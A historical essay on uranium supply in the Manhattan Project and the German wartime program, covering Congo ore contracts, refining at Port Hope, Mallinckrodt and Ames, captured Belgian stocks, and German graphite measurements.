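| Contract date | Ore, short tons | Oxide content | Oxide in the ore, short tons | Price per pound of oxide | Who kept the radium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1942 | 2,100 | 65% | 1,365 | not known | mostly African Metals |
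| 8 December 1942 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | not known | mostly African Metals |
| Spring 1943 | 280 | 70% | 196 | $1.045 | African Metals for 60% of the ore, the US for the rest |
| May 1943 | 530 | 65% | 345 | $1.25 | African Metals |
| May 1943 | 1,075 | 20% | 215 | $1.25 | African Metals |
| May 1943 | 10,250 | 10% | 1,025 | $1.25 | African Metals |
| May 1943 | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | $1.25 | African Metals |
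| 5 December 1943 | 12,000 | 2.6% | about 320 | $1.125 | the US |
| 5 December 1943 | 200 to 250 | 50 to 60% | about 125 | $1.40 | African Metals |
| 5 December 1943 | 275 | 20% | 55 | $1.35 | African Metals |

The ore adds up to about 29,700 short tons, matching the army's total for African ore bought under its contracts. Ore containing at least 65 percent uranium oxide made up only a tenth of that weight but held nearly half of the oxide. The average grade was about 13 percent, roughly thirteen times that of Great Bear Lake ore. Histories that give 65 percent as the grade of the Congo ore are describing the best lots.

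Some articles also confuse ore grade with enrichment. Consortium News described Shinkolobwe ore as containing up to 75 percent "enriched uranium". No ore is enriched, and uranium from the Congo takes as much work to enrich as uranium from Colorado sand.

The company wanted the radium for its commercial value. Under the spring 1943 contract, the government paid $12 a milligram for the radium in part of the ore. At the prices then set, a ton of 70 percent ore held about $2,400 worth of radium and $1,400 worth of uranium. In the May contract, the government guaranteed that refiners would recover at least 95 percent of the radium and agreed to pay for each milligram they missed. The refiners returned the radium in a wet sludge, and the army had to store most of the sludge until ships could reach Antwerp again.

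### The mine, the railways and the ships

The closed workings at Shinkolobwe had flooded, but most of the ore the American army bought in 1942 and 1943 was already above ground, although some accounts say army engineers restored the mine soon after Nichols's purchase. The May 1943 contract gave the army first claim on similar ore mined before May 27. In December the army ordered a few hundred tons from an open cut at the surface.

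In the autumn of 1943, Groves tried to get the underground mine reopened. Sengier reported that it could yield another 9,100 tons of ore at 50 to 60 percent oxide, but that draining the mine, installing equipment and finding workers would take 18 to 20 months. The repairs would cost about $350,000, and diverting electricity from the copper mines another $200,000. The British, American and Belgian governments did not reach terms until May 1944, and on Sengier's schedule full production could not begin before the end of 1945.

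The ore was dangerous to the Congolese laborers who dug and loaded it. By the ratio used in one of the contracts, a ton of 65 percent ore contained about 190 milligrams of radium, which gives off penetrating radiation and the radioactive gas radon. Union Minière housed its African workers in fenced company compounds, so some of them also lived close to the mine. At Great Bear Lake in Canada, radon built up in the tunnels when managers reduced the ventilation to help thaw the rock.

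At first the ore went by rail to Lobito, a port in neutral Angola that the Americans thought insecure. From late January 1943 they sent it north through Belgian territory instead. Trains took it to Port-Francqui on the Kasai River, barges carried it to Léopoldville, and another railway ran from there to Matadi, the Congo's one seaport. The barrels were labeled "Special Cobalt". Army engineers improved the railways, the port and two airfields. Pan American's flying boats carried some of the uranium.

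Sengier advised shipping the ore on 16-knot freighters that could outrun submarines, rather than in convoys. The first left on 10 October 1942 with 250 tons. From December to May, about 410 tons a month crossed the Atlantic. Two ships sank with a total of about 180 tons of ore. The first sank after a submarine attack in late 1942 and the second in early 1943, probably in an accident, although the contract records list enemy action as the cause of both losses.

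The losses hardly mattered, because ore was arriving faster than the refineries could treat it. The lots bought in the Congo in December 1942 averaged a little over 40 percent oxide. At that grade, 410 tons of ore held about 170 tons of oxide, but Port Hope could produce at most 140 tons a month, even after the army paid to expand it. The army stored the surplus at a depot in upstate New York, then at Oak Ridge, and from November 1943 at a warehouse in Middlesex, New Jersey.

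### From ore to metal

Black oxide straight from Port Hope was useless in a reactor because it was only about 97 percent pure, and the rest could include gadolinium and other rare earths that absorb neutrons strongly. Port Hope could have purified it further by repeating its chemical baths, but this was slow and costly, so the army left the job to Mallinckrodt in St. Louis.

In April 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, asked the company whether it could make very pure uranium compounds on an industrial scale. Chemists had known for a century that uranyl nitrate dissolves in ether and most impurities do not, but nobody had used this commercially because ether easily explodes. The Mallinckrodt process went as follows:

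1. Workers dissolved black oxide in hot nitric acid, which produced uranyl nitrate, then filtered and concentrated the solution.
2. They pumped the molten nitrate into ether chilled to 0 °C. The uranium went into the ether, leaving most of the impurities behind.
3. They washed the uranium back out with water and boiled off the remaining ether. Heating left orange oxide (UO3).
4. They heated the orange oxide in hydrogen to make brown oxide (UO2).

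Mallinckrodt's pilot plant, in an alley, produced its first purified nitrate on 16 May, and by July the company was making a ton of brown oxide a day. It finished the first 60 tons before the government had signed a contract for them. Monthly capacity eventually reached 150 tons, three times the design capacity, and costs fell so far that Mallinckrodt refunded $332,000. By then the army was guarding the deliveries closely. The Manhattan Engineer District's *Shipment Security Survey at Mallinckrodt Chemical Works* (1945) followed a November 1944 inspection that covered incoming and outgoing materials.

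Calutrons, which separated isotopes with magnets, used uranium tetrachloride made from orange oxide. The gaseous diffusion plant used uranium hexafluoride. Reactors worked best with uranium metal, the hardest product to make. Before the war, Westinghouse had sold the metal in quarter-sized pieces for about $20 a gram. One of Compton's physicists wanted a sphere the size of an orange and calculated that it would cost $200,000 and take a year to make. Another firm, Metal Hydrides, made a few pounds by a different method, but the metal contained too much boron.

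Frank Spedding's group at Iowa State College in Ames found a better way to make uranium metal. The chemists heated brown oxide in hydrogen fluoride to make uranium tetrafluoride, known as green salt, then packed the salt with calcium into a lined steel vessel and heated it. The calcium combined with the fluorine and left molten uranium, which sank and solidified below the slag. The first attempt, on 3 August 1942, made a 20-gram button. By September the group was casting five-kilogram billets. Ames alone made 882 tons of metal at an average of $1.56 a pound, nearly 6,000 times cheaper than the prewar metal.

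The need for purification also explains why Congo ore probably played no part in Fermi's first reactor, CP-1. The reactor used oxide purified by Mallinckrodt and metal made from it, and the committee had bought the raw oxide from Eldorado. Sengier released his first 100 tons of ore for testing less than three months before CP-1 went critical.

Refining cost much more than ore. By 1 January 1947, when a civilian agency took over the bomb project, the army had spent about $27.6 million on raw materials and $58.6 million on refining and processing. Research and quality control cost another $3.4 million. All of this came to less than 5 percent of the project's wartime cost.

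Port Hope did more of the early refining than any other plant, but other North American plants could also treat Congo ore, contrary to Science for Peace's claim that only Port Hope could. Under one of the 1943 contracts, a hundred long tons went to the Vitro company's works in Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, and the Linde company's plant at Tonawanda, New York, treated low-grade Congo ore through most of 1944. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) points out that the project mixed the oxide from all its sources, so nobody can tell which mine supplied the uranium for a particular bomb.

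### What had arrived by August 1945

The army's rounded total for the black oxide it had acquired by the end of 1946 is about 9,100 tons, but the separate entries add up to about 9,270 tons. Of that sum, 68.3 percent came from the Congo, 13.2 percent from Colorado and 11.1 percent from Canada. The remaining 7.3 percent came from purchased commercial stocks and uranium captured in Europe, much of which was also from the Congo. The last column of the table shows the estimated amount available by the end of July 1945.

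| Source | Black oxide to 1 January 1947, tons | Estimate to the end of July 1945, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Congo | 6,340 | 3,000 |
| Colorado Plateau | 1,220 | 960 |
| Canada | 1,030 contracted, 770 refined | 530 |
| Commercial stocks | 240 | 240 |
| Captured in Europe | 440 | uncertain |

The Congo estimate counts the oxide in ore due for delivery by about August 1944, minus the ore lost at sea. It excludes the December 1943 contracts because their deliveries could run into 1946. Most of the other 3,300 tons arrived in the United States and Britain after Japan's surrender, with 770 tons of oxide delivered by the end of March 1946 and another 1,786 tons in the next three months. The Congo's share was a little under two-thirds both during the war and in the final total, but less than half of its recorded tonnage could have affected the war.

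The Canadian and Colorado estimates make the simplifying assumption that production was steady. The Canadian estimate spreads refining from May 1942, when monthly shipments began, to the end of 1946, which gives about 14 tons of oxide a month. The Colorado estimate runs from July 1943, when Linde opened its plant, to February 1946, when it ran out of American concentrate, and gives about 38 tons a month.

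Published figures for both sources contain errors that affect such a comparison. One account has monthly production at Great Bear Lake falling from 80,000 short tons in August 1943 to 18,454 in December. At 1 percent oxide, the August ore alone would have contained almost as much uranium as the mine supplied during the whole project. The unit was probably pounds of oxide, which would mean 36 tons in August and 8 in December, a range that fits the estimate of 14. The Colorado tailings must have averaged at least 0.36 percent oxide, not the 0.25 percent that most accounts give, because the army got 1,224 tons of oxide from 344,000 tons of tailings.

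### The bombs of 1945 without Congo ore

Once refined, uranium from a poor ore is as good as any other, so the quantity available by a given date matters much more than the ore's grade. Mills in Colorado turned tailings into concentrates of 10 to 50 percent oxide, and Canadian concentrates reached Port Hope at 35 to 50 percent. The low grade of other ores is nonetheless a common reason for thinking Congo ore indispensable. Lauria (2025), in *ATOMIC BOMBINGS AT 80*, writes that most other mines had ore with less than 1 percent uranium, which was considered inadequate for the first bombs.

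Reactors needed most of the uranium. Each of the three at Hanford held about 230 tons of metal, and they started up in September 1944, December 1944 and February 1945. The X-10 pile at Oak Ridge could hold another 109 tons.

Enrichment needed less uranium, but the amount is harder to establish. According to one published figure, the Harshaw company delivered 1,465 tons of uranium hexafluoride by 1 January 1945, which would have taken nearly 1,000 tons of uranium and changed the calculation. But the same amount appears elsewhere as the company's total to 1 January 1947, and its first contract called for only 5 tons a week during 1944. The later date is almost certainly correct. The table below uses a generous estimate of 250 tons of uranium for all the enrichment plants. Oak Ridge had shipped 52.5 kg of uranium-235 by mid-July 1945, about 3 percent of the uranium-235 in 250 tons of uranium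 (Wellerstein 2025, *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*).

The table's supply figures include Canadian and Colorado production at the rates estimated above, plus 120 tons of oxide from commercial stocks. They exclude the other half of those stocks because African Metals seems to have sold it. Each row compares the uranium needed with the uranium available three months earlier, on the assumption that turning oxide into finished fuel took three months.

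| Stage | Total uranium needed, tons | Uranium available without the Congo, tons |
|---|---|---|
| First Hanford reactor, September 1944 | 590 | 800 |
| Second reactor, December 1944 | 820 | 930 |
| Third reactor, February 1945 | 1,050 | 1,020 |
| Replacement fuel, to July 1945 | 1,230 | 1,240 |

In the last row, replacement fuel is the roughly 180 tons needed to produce all the plutonium Hanford had separated by the end of September, at 24 tons of fuel per 6 kg of plutonium. Fuel had to cool for weeks before chemists could process it, so much of what they treated in August and September had left the reactors by July.

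On these figures, uranium from outside the Congo was enough for two Hanford reactors, X-10 and the enrichment plants. The third Hanford reactor might have been delayed or run short of replacement fuel. This would not have stopped the Hiroshima bomb, because the feed for its 64 kg of enriched uranium was a small part of the total. Oak Ridge finished sending that enriched uranium only in mid-July 1945, and more ore would not have made the plants work faster.

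If the third reactor had never run and plutonium deliveries had been a third lower, the Nagasaki bomb would have been ready up to five weeks later, in mid-September at the latest. This estimate is based on Wellerstein's reading of a Los Alamos inventory. The July test and the Nagasaki bomb together used about 12.4 kg of plutonium. Los Alamos had received that much by 27 June and had 18.7 kg by 1 August. With a third less, it would have reached 12.4 kg at about the beginning of August. The delay would probably have been shorter than five weeks, because the third reactor started last and so contributed less than a third of this plutonium.

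This calculation's weakest assumption is that production was steady. If only half as much Canadian and Colorado uranium had been ready by early 1945, Hanford could have fueled at most one reactor, and the plutonium bombs would have been delayed until the end of the year or later. The Hiroshima bomb would still have been possible on schedule if the army had given the enrichment plants priority for the uranium. The estimate may also be too low, because Eldorado put Canadian orders aside to refine Congo ore, and Linde switched from American to Congo ore for a year. Without the Congo ore, both companies could have refined their local ores sooner, and the army would have had more reason to buy Colorado tailings early.

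The United States therefore did not need ore from the Congo to build a bomb in 1945. The ore may have brought the Nagasaki bomb forward by a few weeks, but its main effect was to give the project a very large surplus of uranium. Including the Congo ore, the army had obtained about 4,000 tons of uranium by the end of July 1945, more than three times the estimated need, although some of it was still in unrefined ore.

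That margin mattered more in 1942 than it seems to in hindsight, because nobody yet knew how much uranium a production reactor would hold or which route to a bomb would work. At the estimated rates, the other sources would have supplied only about 940 of the 1,500 tons of oxide that the army first wanted by mid-1944. With that shortfall, planners might have built fewer reactors or postponed one of the routes. Sengier's ore let them start on all the routes at once, before they knew whether the Colorado mills could deliver.

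## Germany's uranium from Joachimsthal and Belgium

Germany, like the United States, had much more uranium than it used. It controlled the Joachimsthal mine from 1938 and captured Union Minière's stock in Belgium in 1940. But its physicists never put more than about 25 tons of oxide or 2 tons of metal into a single pile, and in 1945 American troops found most of the Belgian material still in storage.

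### Joachimsthal and the export ban

Germany acquired Joachimsthal in the autumn of 1938, when it annexed the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Chemists in Berlin did not discover fission until the end of that year, so nuclear research cannot have been a motive.

The first attempt to reserve uranium for research came the following spring. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, heard a colleague lecture on fission and wrote to the education ministry about it. His letter reached Abraham Esau, who ran the physics section of the Reich Research Council. Esau called a conference in Berlin on 29 April 1939, and, by Reed's account, the participants recommended securing all uranium stocks in Germany and banning their export. This was only advice, but Esau started collecting uranium oxide. Within days of the outbreak of war in September, the army told him to stop his research and took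 over his oxide.

At its prewar rate of 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year, Joachimsthal would have produced about 100 to 130 tons between the annexation and the end of the war. That much oxide contains 83 to 110 tons of uranium. Output may have risen during the war, but Allied intelligence saw no sign of a large increase. General Groves called the mine "not a particularly significant source" in his memoir, as quoted in *Ein erster Schritt zum Kalten Krieg* (Schüttmann and Schnatz, 1998). From July 1944 his officers in London had aircraft photograph the area regularly. They measured the waste heaps in successive photographs under a microscope and estimated the mine's daily production from these measurements and a rough knowledge of how rich the ore was. They also looked for new shafts and found nothing unusual. But their measurements covered only the last ten months of the war.

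### The captured stock at Olen

Union Minière refined its Congo ore at Olen, in northern Belgium. *Storage of historical radioactive materials in Olen well under control*, published by the company's successor, Umicore, dates the first radium and uranium products there to 1922. When Joliot approached Union Minière in May 1939, it had more than 1,000 tons of uranium oxide in Belgium. A year later, the German army captured the stock there, which the encyclopedia article *Union Minière du Haut Katanga* puts at about 1,200 tons of uranium.

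The figure of 1,200 tons is probably the weight of the material, not of the uranium in it. Schüttmann and Schnatz, drawing on Groves, describe the stock as purified uranium, which in this trade meant refined compounds. The stock would have contained about 1,020 tons of uranium if it was all black oxide, or about 770 tons if it was all sodium uranate, which the company also sold.

Some sources give a much higher figure, about 3,200 tons of uranium compounds. The two figures could describe the same uranium only if the compounds averaged less than 40 percent uranium. That is too low for either refined product, but possible for a mixture that included a lot of ore. The lower figure fits better with both the quantity in Belgium in 1939 and the quantities that Allied troops later recovered.

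The material left Belgium over several years. Company records that American investigators saw in Brussels in 1944 listed shipments to Germany before and during the occupation. About two tons of sodium uranate seized from Union Minière had reached Berlin by the autumn of 1940, when Gottfried von Droste stacked it into a three-foot cube at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry. The experiment produced no notable result, and Reed suspects that the uranate was impure. Nearly all of the stock had left Belgium by September 1944, when fewer than 70 tons remained.

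The occupiers built anti-aircraft positions around the Olen works, which processed copper and cobalt as well as uranium. Liberation Route Europe's *A German defence belt around "Union Minière"* links these defences to the uranium and to German plans for an atomic weapon, but the copper and cobalt were reason enough to defend the works.

### From oxide to metal

The Berlin chemical company Auergesellschaft, or Auer, refined much of Germany's uranium. Its head of research, Nikolaus Riehl, had trained under Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner, and before the war he offered the army Auer's experience with uranium and thorium. The army ordered pure uranium oxide, which Auer made at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Most of the Joachimsthal ore went there. Another company, Degussa, turned oxide into metal. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues,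 2026) credits Degussa with almost all of the oxide as well, but the army's order makes Auer the more likely source of most of it.

The two companies delivered at least the amount of uranium in the German piles. The table takes its amounts from Reed's survey and omits some of the smaller piles.

| Pile | Date | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | May to June 1940 | 0.2 tons of oxide |
| Berlin, Institute for Chemistry | Autumn 1940 | about 2 tons of sodium uranate |
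| Heidelberg | Late 1940 | about 4 tons of oxide |
| Berlin, Institute for Physics | Winter 1940–41 | 6.8 tons of oxide |
| Leipzig L-IV | May 1942 | over 0.75 tons of metal powder |
| Gottow G-I | Summer 1942 | about 25 tons of oxide |
| Berlin B-VI | 1944 | 0.9 to 2.1 tons of metal plates |
| Berlin B-VII | Late 1944 | 1.25 tons of metal plates |
| Haigerloch B-VIII | Spring 1945 | 1.5 tons of metal cubes |

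Werner Heisenberg, the theoretical physicist who led the work in Leipzig and later in Berlin, preferred layers of uranium. Kurt Diebner, an army physicist whose group worked at the Gottow proving ground south of Berlin, used separate lumps. He poured the 25 tons of oxide into 6,802 cavities in a block of paraffin wax. For his next piles he had five-centimeter cubes of uranium metal made, and used 108 at first and then 240. Heisenberg's group adopted the cubes only for its last pile.

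By the end of the war there were between 1,064 and 1,110 cubes, weighing about 2.5 tons. With the powder destroyed in an explosion at Leipzig in June 1942 and the 2.1 tons of plates, the total is at least 5.3 tons of metal, assuming nobody recast plates as cubes. That is about a ton a year from 1940 to 1944. Degussa may have made more, since these figures count only metal that went into a pile or became cubes.

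Degussa's metal was not very pure. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as an estimated 7.1 parts per million of boron would. The metal was also slightly porous. Using helium gas, Park and colleagues measured the density of a surviving cube at 18.53 grams per cubic centimeter, compared with 19.01 for solid uranium. The pores hardly mattered, because solid metal would have raised the multiplication factor k of the Haigerloch pile by only about 0.0004.

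The effect of the impurities is harder to isolate. The same group calculated that a German pile with about 3.8 tons of heavy water would have needed 3.0 tons of metal to become critical. CP-3, the American heavy-water reactor, needed 2.5 tons of metal with the same amount of heavy water. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the German metal, but their model also assumes heavy water that was only 96.8 percent pure, which must account for some of it. Half a ton is therefore an upper estimate of the extra uranium needed because of impurities in the metal, and Germany had enough ore to supply it.

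Bombing cannot explain why Germany made so little uranium metal. American aircraft destroyed the Oranienburg works on 15 March 1945, only a few weeks before the war ended. Earlier raids did disrupt the laboratories, and part of the physics institute left Berlin in the summer of 1943.

### Where the surviving metal came from

Two cubes and a plate of wartime uranium give direct evidence of which ore the Germans refined. Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues analyzed metal from all three in *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* (2015). One cube, found in southern Germany, supplied only 180 milligrams of powder. The museum at Haigerloch, which owned the other, let the researchers cut off a 47.8-gram slice. The plate turned up in 2000 at an institute in Heidelberg, and they attributed it to the experiments of Karl Wirtz, a member of Heisenberg's group. For comparison, they tested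 a half-refined uranium compound from Otto Hahn's laboratory, ore from Joachimsthal and Shinkolobwe, and ore concentrate from the Congo.

Researchers dated the metal from the decay of uranium-234 into thorium-230. Refining removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows how long ago the metal was last purified. The method has to be very sensitive, because only about one uranium-234 atom in 5,000 decays in 70 years.

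| Sample | Date from alpha particles | Date from mass spectrometry |
|---|---|---|
| First cube | December 1943, ± 1.5 years | September 1943, ± 2 years |
| Museum cube | June 1944, ± 0.8 years | September 1943, ± 0.5 years |
| Plate | August 1940, ± 0.3 years | not measured |

The results fit the historical record, which says Degussa made the cubes in 1943 and 1944. The plate's date is more surprising, because the piles that used plates ran in 1944. Mayer and colleagues interpret the dates as when the metal was cast. But the metal would look older than it is if the refiners left some thorium behind. The plate could also be newer than its date if somebody recast old metal without removing the thorium. If the date is right, Germany was making uranium metal two years before the group at Ames.

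One of two chemical traces that identify the mine is the ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86, which are strontium atoms of different weights. The ratio depends on the age and type of the ore. It is between 0.703 and 0.707 in Joachimsthal ore and 0.711 in the Congo concentrate. The ratio was 0.7037 in the museum cube and 0.7078 in the plate. Allowing for measurement error, both are below the Congo value and consistent with Joachimsthal.

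The rare earths, a family of metals that partly remain with uranium through refining, gave a clearer result. In Joachimsthal ore, the concentration of europium differs sharply from those of neighboring rare earths, and the heavier rare earths are scarce. Congo ore has no such irregularity at europium, and its concentrations are highest for the rare earths of middle weight. The metal samples and Hahn's compound all had the Joachimsthal pattern.

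None of this rules out German use of the Belgian stock. The plate dates from only a few months after the invasion of Belgium, so its makers probably had little chance to refine captured material. The cubes are better evidence, because Germany had held that stock for three years by the time Degussa made them. But the first cube was too small a sample for the full set of tests, so only one cube out of more than a thousand represents the late production. A small amount of Congo uranium in the mix could also have gone unnoticed. The study also does not cover the 25 tons of oxide in Diebner's pile. The sodium uranate in Berlin shows that at least one pile contained Belgian material.

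Mayer and colleagues also looked for signs that a reactor had run. The proportion of uranium-235 was natural, so nobody had enriched the metal. A reactor would have left uranium-236 and plutonium in the metal, but the samples contained no more of either than natural ore can. This rules out any long operation but not a very short one, because the metal already held about 1.5 parts of natural plutonium in a hundred trillion. They calculated that four and a half minutes at half a watt, as in Fermi's first run, would have added less than a tenth of that. At the usual rate of about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, the Haigerloch pile would have needed about an hour at half a watt to double the amount. The evidence that the pile never became critical therefore comes from the wartime measurements.

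### What lay unused in 1945

Alsos, the American intelligence mission that investigated German nuclear research, followed the Allied armies into Brussels in September 1944. Its military commander, Colonel Boris Pash, found signs in Union Minière's offices that some uranium was still in Belgium. His men located it between the front lines in the British sector, and 68 tons went to the United States. In October they recovered another 30 tons of Belgian uranium at Toulouse, in southern France.

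Pash seized the main stock on 17 April 1945 at Stassfurt, in central Germany. Published figures for it range from half a ton to 1,100 tons. The low figure cannot be right, because the American army's accounts list about 440 tons of black oxide captured in Europe, and the lots from Belgium and Toulouse could have accounted for only about a quarter of that. Stassfurt is the only other known find large enough to account for the rest.

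The three lots, including the 1,100 tons at Stassfurt, add up to 1,198 tons, almost exactly the amount that Germany is supposed to have captured in 1940. The match is too close to take literally, since the Germans had used at least a couple of tons. A historian may have calculated one figure from the other. If the figures are independent, they suggest that Germany used very little of the Belgian stock.

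They also suggest that much of the stock was less refined than Groves's officers thought. If all 1,198 tons appear in the American accounts as 440 tons of oxide, the material averaged only 37 percent oxide. But some of it may have stayed in Britain. The Belgian stock therefore contained between about 370 tons of uranium, the amount in the American accounts, and 1,020 tons, the amount if all of it was pure black oxide.

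Heisenberg's group buried the 664 cubes from the Haigerloch pile in a field, where Alsos dug them up. The other 400 or so cubes were probably with Diebner's group, which had moved to Stadtilm in central Germany. Park and colleagues think most of the Haigerloch cubes went to the United States, where workers melted them down for the American nuclear stockpile. The cubes weighed 1.5 tons, so they would have made up less than one percent of a Hanford reactor's fuel load. Reed (2019, *A note on German uranium stores*) thinks most of the plates went to Oak Ridge or Hanford too.

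Only 14 cubes have a known location today. Some physicists who acquired cubes gave them away as souvenirs. According to Live Science's *Nazi bomb plot cubes could finally be identified*, the Smithsonian Institution has one found in a drawer in New Jersey. Another was found in a German creek, where Heisenberg supposedly threw it while fleeing the Allied advance.

The size of a stock did not reliably indicate what its owner meant to do with it. In the autumn of 1944, Alsos investigators learned that Auer had taken over a French company, Terres-Rares, and shipped its large supply of thorium to Germany. They feared that German nuclear research was further advanced than they had thought. ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996), which retells the story from the memoir of the mission's scientific head, reports that Auer wanted the thorium because it expected to lose its war business and held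 a patent for thorium toothpaste.

### The stock in bombs

American wartime figures for the natural uranium needed per bomb were 8,300 kg for the Hiroshima type and 24,000 kg for the Nagasaki type. These amounts give an idea of how useful Germany's uranium was for making bombs.

| Stock | Uranium, tons | Hiroshima-type bombs | Nagasaki-type bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joachimsthal, 1938 to 1945, at the prewar rate | 83 to 110 | 10 to 13 | 3 to 4 |
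| Belgian stock, low estimate | 370 | 45 | 15 |
| Belgian stock, high estimate | 1,020 | 123 | 42 |
| Metal known from the piles and cubes | 5.3 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Together, Joachimsthal and the Belgian stock held enough uranium for roughly 19 to 47 plutonium bombs. These numbers reflect only the ore supply. Germany had no large-scale uranium enrichment plant and no working reactor. The Hiroshima column also assumes that almost all the uranium-235 could be recovered.

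An official 1945 paper on world supplies, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, put the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic energy project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Germany captured several times that amount in Belgium. Even on the low estimate, the Belgian uranium would have filled one Hanford reactor and the X-10 pile at Oak Ridge.

### Ore, refining or priority

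Joachimsthal alone could have supplied all the uranium in the German piles. By the summer of 1942 the mine would have produced 55 to 75 tons of oxide under German control, more than enough for every pile already built, even if the physicists had used fresh oxide each time. That spring Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel estimated that a reactor would need about 10 tons of solid uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water. Making that much metal required about 12 tons of oxide, less than a year's output from the mine. This may be why Degussa made its metal from Joachimsthal ore even though the Belgian stock was much larger.

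Germany was not behind in refining at first either. Diebner had 25 tons of oxide in the summer of 1942, not far short of the 37 tons Fermi put into CP-1 that December. Leipzig had three-quarters of a ton of uranium metal powder in May 1942, three months before Ames first succeeded in making the metal. Mallinckrodt's oxide was probably purer by the end of the year, but the two programs had comparable quantities.

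The German and American programs diverged over the following months. CP-1 held about 5.6 tons of metal in addition to its oxide, as much as all the German metal in the table above. Ames alone eventually made 882 tons. The Haigerloch pile had 1.5 tons of metal and no oxide. Because Heisenberg used heavy water, the comparison with Fermi's graphite pile overstates how far behind he was as an experimenter, but not the gap in industrial capacity. Reed notes that Heisenberg's large plate experiment was to contain 3 tons of metal, at a time when a single load for X-10 was more than 100 tons.

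German companies made little uranium metal largely because nobody ordered more. In December 1941 the army cut its funding and decided to hand the project back to the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker for a large reactor. Germany was not planning any production reactors, so it had no need for a plant that could make a hundred tons of metal.

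Even with a higher priority, uranium work would have faced other shortages. Steel output in 1941 met only half of the armed forces' needs, as Park and colleagues point out, and coal was millions of tons short. But refining had been one of the cheaper parts of the American program, and Germany could probably have found the means to make uranium metal if its leaders had wanted a reactor industry. It would have had much more trouble building the reactors, chemical plants and enrichment works.

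Germany may have had enough uranium metal for a single experimental reactor by 1944. Park and colleagues put the requirement at 3.0 to 4.1 tons, depending on how much heavy water the pile contained. They conclude that Germany was short of uranium, but their German total counts only the cubes. Adding the plates brings it to about 4.6 tons, which would have been enough if the two groups had pooled their metal and had about twice as much heavy water.

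## Heavy water at Vemork and the attacks on it

Nearly all of Germany's heavy water came from Norsk Hydro's factory at Vemork in southern Norway, and Germany needed it only because its physicists had given up on graphite. Between November 1942 and February 1944 the Allies attacked this supply four times, and about 80 people died. The attacks roughly halved the amount of heavy water that reached Germany, mostly because of an American bombing raid that barely damaged the heavy-water equipment.

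### Bothe's graphite measurement

In two reports for the army, dated December 1939 and February 1940, Heisenberg compared the possible moderators. He thought the most reliable reactor would use enriched uranium and ordinary water, but enrichment was too expensive. That left heavy water and carbon, and nobody knew exactly how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists measure absorption as a cross-section, the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron. Heisenberg predicted 3 millibarns for carbon (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimeters). Karl-Heinz Höcker, a graduate student in the program, calculated that neutrons could multiply in a carbon pile only if carbon's cross-section was at most 7.8 millibarns.

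Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen set out to measure it in Heidelberg. They built a tightly packed sphere from bricks of Siemens electrographite, the purest carbon that German industry made in bulk, and let neutrons from a radon-beryllium source spread through it. The less a material absorbs, the farther slow neutrons travel in it, and physicists call the typical distance the diffusion length. Bothe and Jensen (1941), in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*, a ten-page report dated 20 January, put it at 36 cm. The capture cross-section then follows from a formula:

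capture = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume, "scattering" is the cross-section for a neutron to bounce off a carbon nucleus, and L is the diffusion length. The result for the graphite was 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this came from impurities, the two men burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 millibarns for carbon itself, with an uncertainty of 1. Even pure carbon seemed to lie at Höcker's limit, and Bothe concluded that it could hardly serve as a moderator.

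Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, repeated the experiment in a computer simulation and found that the measured length was right but that Bothe had made two errors in interpreting it. He used a scattering value of 4 barns, as Heisenberg had, instead of the correct 4.93, which made the capture figure about a fifth too high. His larger error was to blame the carbon for absorption caused by boron, which absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly. He missed the boron because much of it escapes as vapor when graphite burns, leaving too little in the ash, and because a colleague in Berlin had also looked for it in electrographite and found none.

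After the war Heisenberg suggested that air between the bricks had spoiled the experiment. The simulation rules this out, because just 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

The table compares the Siemens graphite with the American grades that Fermi's group tested. It uses the capture values that Park and colleagues corrected with modern data. The American diffusion lengths were calculated from the original wartime capture values with the formula above, and the length for pure carbon was calculated assuming the same density.

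| Material | Ash | Diffusion length, cm | Capture, millibarns | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 0.092% | 35 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon AGX | 0.075% | 44 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite DCC | 0.053% | 45 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 0.045% | 48 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon AGOT | 0.030% | 51 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | none | 58 | 3.2 | 0 |

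Bothe's measured diffusion length was correct for the Siemens graphite he had. The figure of about 50 cm, often quoted as the true value he missed, is for AGOT, the purest graphite in CP-1. With a cross section of 7.7 millibarns, the Siemens graphite falls just inside Höcker's limit, but a pile made from it would have had to be too much larger than CP-1 to be practical.

### Purer graphite in the United States

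Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who worked with Fermi at Columbia University, began asking companies for their purest graphite in July 1939. He wanted four short tons, apparently more than any American customer had ever ordered. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, describes how the Columbia group stacked graphite into a column 3 feet square and 8 feet high, put a neutron source in it, and placed small pieces of rhodium, indium or iodine at different points. The neutrons made these pieces radioactive, so their activity showed how many neutrons had reached each point.

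In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's capture cross-section at 3.0 millibarns. This was close to the modern value, but only because errors in the method had pushed the result down. When the group repeated the measurement in 1942, it got 4.9 millibarns.

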